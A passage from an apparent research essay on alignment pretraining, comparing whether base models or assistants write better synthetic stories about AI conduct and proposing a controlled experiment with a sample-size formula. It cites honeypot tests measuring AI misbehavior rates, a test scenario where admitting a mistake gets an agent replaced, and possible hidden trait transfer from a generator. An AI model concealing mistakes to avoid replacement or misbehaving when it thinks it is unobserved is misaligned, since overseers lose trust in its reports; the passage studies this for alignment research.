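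The scenario documents were repetitive, but each showed an AI making a decision and gave its reasons. Baines and colleagues tested the effect of removing such examples for two of the charter's seven rules, which fine-tuning never demonstrated either. They replaced every document that showed a model applying either rule with the same number of tokens of description. The original documents had raised compliance with the two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and the improvement was smaller without the examples. This suggests that a corpus needs many examples of conduct, so slogans would not be an adequate replacement for stories. A story can provide such examples if it's short and keeps to the point.

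The size of the target model may matter as well. Tice and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too small to generalize from gentle fiction to high-stakes decisions. Results from Minder and colleagues make this more plausible. They used an assistant, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write first-person reflections, which averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The reflections improved performance on moral dilemmas involving AI by about 2 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 18 in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. A small test could therefore miss a benefit that a larger model would get.

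None of this tests the effect of literary quality. Assistants wrote both the stories and the scenario documents, and the two differed in length, subject and form as well as polish. To find out whether better prose helps, researchers would need to train models on well-written and badly written versions of the same stories, and nobody has reported doing so.

### Why the results don't rank the generators

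The table lists the main experiments by what they used. No two rows differ only in the writer.

| Documents | Writer | Amount | Target model | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early stories | A base model | 14 million tokens | A Claude base model | Honeypots |
| Anthropic's later stories | Not stated | 30 million tokens, plus other documents | A Claude base model | Honeypots |
| Scenario documents in the original study | Six assistants | About 5.5 billion tokens | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Questions with two options |
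| Scenario documents at OpenAI | The same six assistants | 340 million tokens | About the size of o4-mini | Questions, chat and agent tests |
| Hyperstition AI's stories | Assistants | 346 or 881 million tokens | 6.9 billion parameters | Questions with two options |
| First-person reflections | One assistant | 2.7 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Moral dilemmas and other tests |

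These studies are weak evidence about the choice of generator, because they also differed in other ways. Anthropic's stories helped and Hyperstition's didn't, which suggests that base models write better ones, but Anthropic also used a more capable target model and a different test. The largest drop in bad answers points the other way, since it came from scenario documents written by assistants. The OpenAI result shows how much the other differences can matter. Its documents came from the same corpus as in the original study, but changing the target model, the amount of text and the tests was enough to remove most of the benefit.

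How a developer prompts a generator can also matter more than which generator they use. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude respond to honeypots and kept only transcripts in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered the misbehavior rate from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions that encouraged Claude to reason openly about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. With the best version, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude wrote both sets of transcripts in response to the same type of scenario, and behaved well in all of them. These were chat transcripts rather than stories, but a comparison between a carefully prompted base model and a carelessly prompted assistant would also mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the generator.

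The generator could also matter if its text matches the later post-training. Minder and colleagues found that the benefit on moral dilemmas appeared only when the later chat training matched the character in the reflections, and not when it used standard answers to the same user requests. The same assistant had written the reflections and the matching answers from the same constitution. The matching answers contained explicit reflections on values, so their content may explain the result better than their style. If style contributes, stories in an assistant's voice would have an advantage, since the target model will later learn to speak in a similar voice.

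### A test that varied only the writer

*Alignment midtraining for animals* includes a small experiment in which three assistants wrote documents from the same template. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 documents from each assistant, then tested how much consideration the models gave to animals. The model trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents scored 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for the one trained on Grok-4-Fast's. Both gaps were statistically significant.

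This is the best evidence that the choice of generator can affect the target model, but it has weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers, so it may have favored the model that had learned Gemini's way of discussing animals. Gemini was also the project's default generator, so the template may have suited it best. If the researchers trained only one model per generator, the significance tests show that those three models differed, but not that a second round of training would produce the same order. All three generators were assistants, and they wrote documents such as policy memos and research abstracts, so the result may not apply to base models or to stories.

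The researchers suggest that Gemini did better because its developer had trained it for a broad range of tasks, while Grok's developer had concentrated on reasoning and Claude Haiku's on speed, but they didn't test this. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which models picked up traits from text with no visible connection to those traits. A generator could in principle pass on some of its values this way, and filtering the stories for bad conduct wouldn't prevent it. If that happens with stories, an assistant with good values might be a safer writer than a base model that can imitate anyone.

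A target model might also be affected by how artificial the stories seem. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models will recognize machine-written fiction as fabricated, partly because nothing else in their training text refers to it, and that they could come to distrust the developers who made it. If so, stories written by a base model might work better if they looked more like ordinary human writing, though other texts wouldn't refer to them either. A reply to *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well such training worked. The reply also recommends telling the model that the stories are synthetic. For current models, the evidence favors the reply, but source reliability is different from a generator's prose style.

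The closest comparison between base models and assistants is still Zhu and colleagues' work on math problems, where base-written drafts did better. That is encouraging for combined methods, but varied math problems teach skills, and it's not obvious that honesty under pressure depends on variety in the same way.

### How to run a direct comparison

A fair test needs two generators that differ as little as possible apart from post-training, such as DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base and the assistant built from it. Each would write stories from the same few thousand premises, and the assistant would produce a third set by making small corrections to the base model's drafts. A reader of Apollo Research's *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* recommended this kind of drafting and refining as a more reliable way to avoid repetitive documents than telling a model what not to write. The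 researchers should spend the same effort on prompts for each method before the test.

Each set should contain 14 million tokens of accepted stories, as in Anthropic's early experiment. The filter should come from a different model family and judge only the AI character's conduct and whether the story follows the premise. People should check a sample from each set for bad stories the filter missed.

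Filtering could still make the sets unequal, because the base model may produce no usable story for some premises, probably including many with the hardest temptations. The researchers should keep only premises for which all three methods succeed, match story lengths, and report which premises they dropped. This would show which method's stories train a model more effectively per token. A developer with a fixed budget also needs a second comparison, in which the researchers spend the same amount on each method and keep every story that passes the filter.

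Two more sets would help explain the results. One would contain stories in which the AI makes the wrong choice, to test whether training on stories about AI misconduct is enough to improve behavior, as it may have been at OpenAI. The other would present the same premises and good choices as plain case reports. Tice and colleagues call for a similar comparison between stories and scenario documents generated from the same source. In the sixth and last condition, the model would train on no extra documents.

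Sensible sizes for the target models would be 12, 27 and about 110 billion parameters, because Baines and colleagues saw effects at those sizes but none in a 4-billion-parameter model, whatever the amount of training text. Starting from existing base models would take less compute than training from scratch, which took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours per model on an H100, a type of AI chip. However, the test couldn't show what the stories would do if they were included throughout pretraining, which Minder and colleagues found more effective for values.

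Each target model should then go through several kinds of post-training, including ordinary chat training, the same training with a few conflicting examples, and reinforcement learning. None of it should directly teach the conduct in the stories, because that could hide any difference between the sets of stories. In work on Gemini 3 Flash, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* found that chat fine-tuning alone could instill the desired traits well enough that they carried over to unfamiliar situations.

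The tests should be far from the stories in both subject and format. If the stories are about hospitals and altered logs, a test might have the target model manage a shipping company's accounts as an agent, where admitting a mistake would get it replaced. The researchers should measure what the model does, not just ask about its values. The ship-dispatching models from Baines and colleagues endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, even when one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

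Repeated training runs are the expensive part. Two models trained on the same stories will differ somewhat by chance, for example because they read them in a different order. Suppose this makes the misbehavior rate vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, and that each model faces n test scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two generators, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

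k = 15.7 × (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / d²

training runs per generator, where p is the average misbehavior rate. If the true rates are 25% and 19%, and each model faces 740 scenarios, one run per generator is enough when σ is zero. When σ is 4 percentage points, it takes eight. Baines and colleagues used one run for most of their conditions, and Tice and colleagues couldn't afford repeats, so σ is mostly unknown for this kind of training. A sensible start would be to train several models on one set of stories and measure it.

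Eight runs for each of the six conditions would require 48 trained models at one size, before any variation in post-training. The researchers could do this at 27 billion parameters and then repeat only the most informative conditions at the other two sizes. If the base model's stories worked better than the assistant's, the edited drafts would be especially useful for explaining why. If training on the edited drafts helped the target model as much as training on the unedited ones, the benefit probably came from the plots and situations, which survive light editing. If the edited drafts worked no better than the assistant's own stories, the editing had probably removed whatever made the base model's stories effective.
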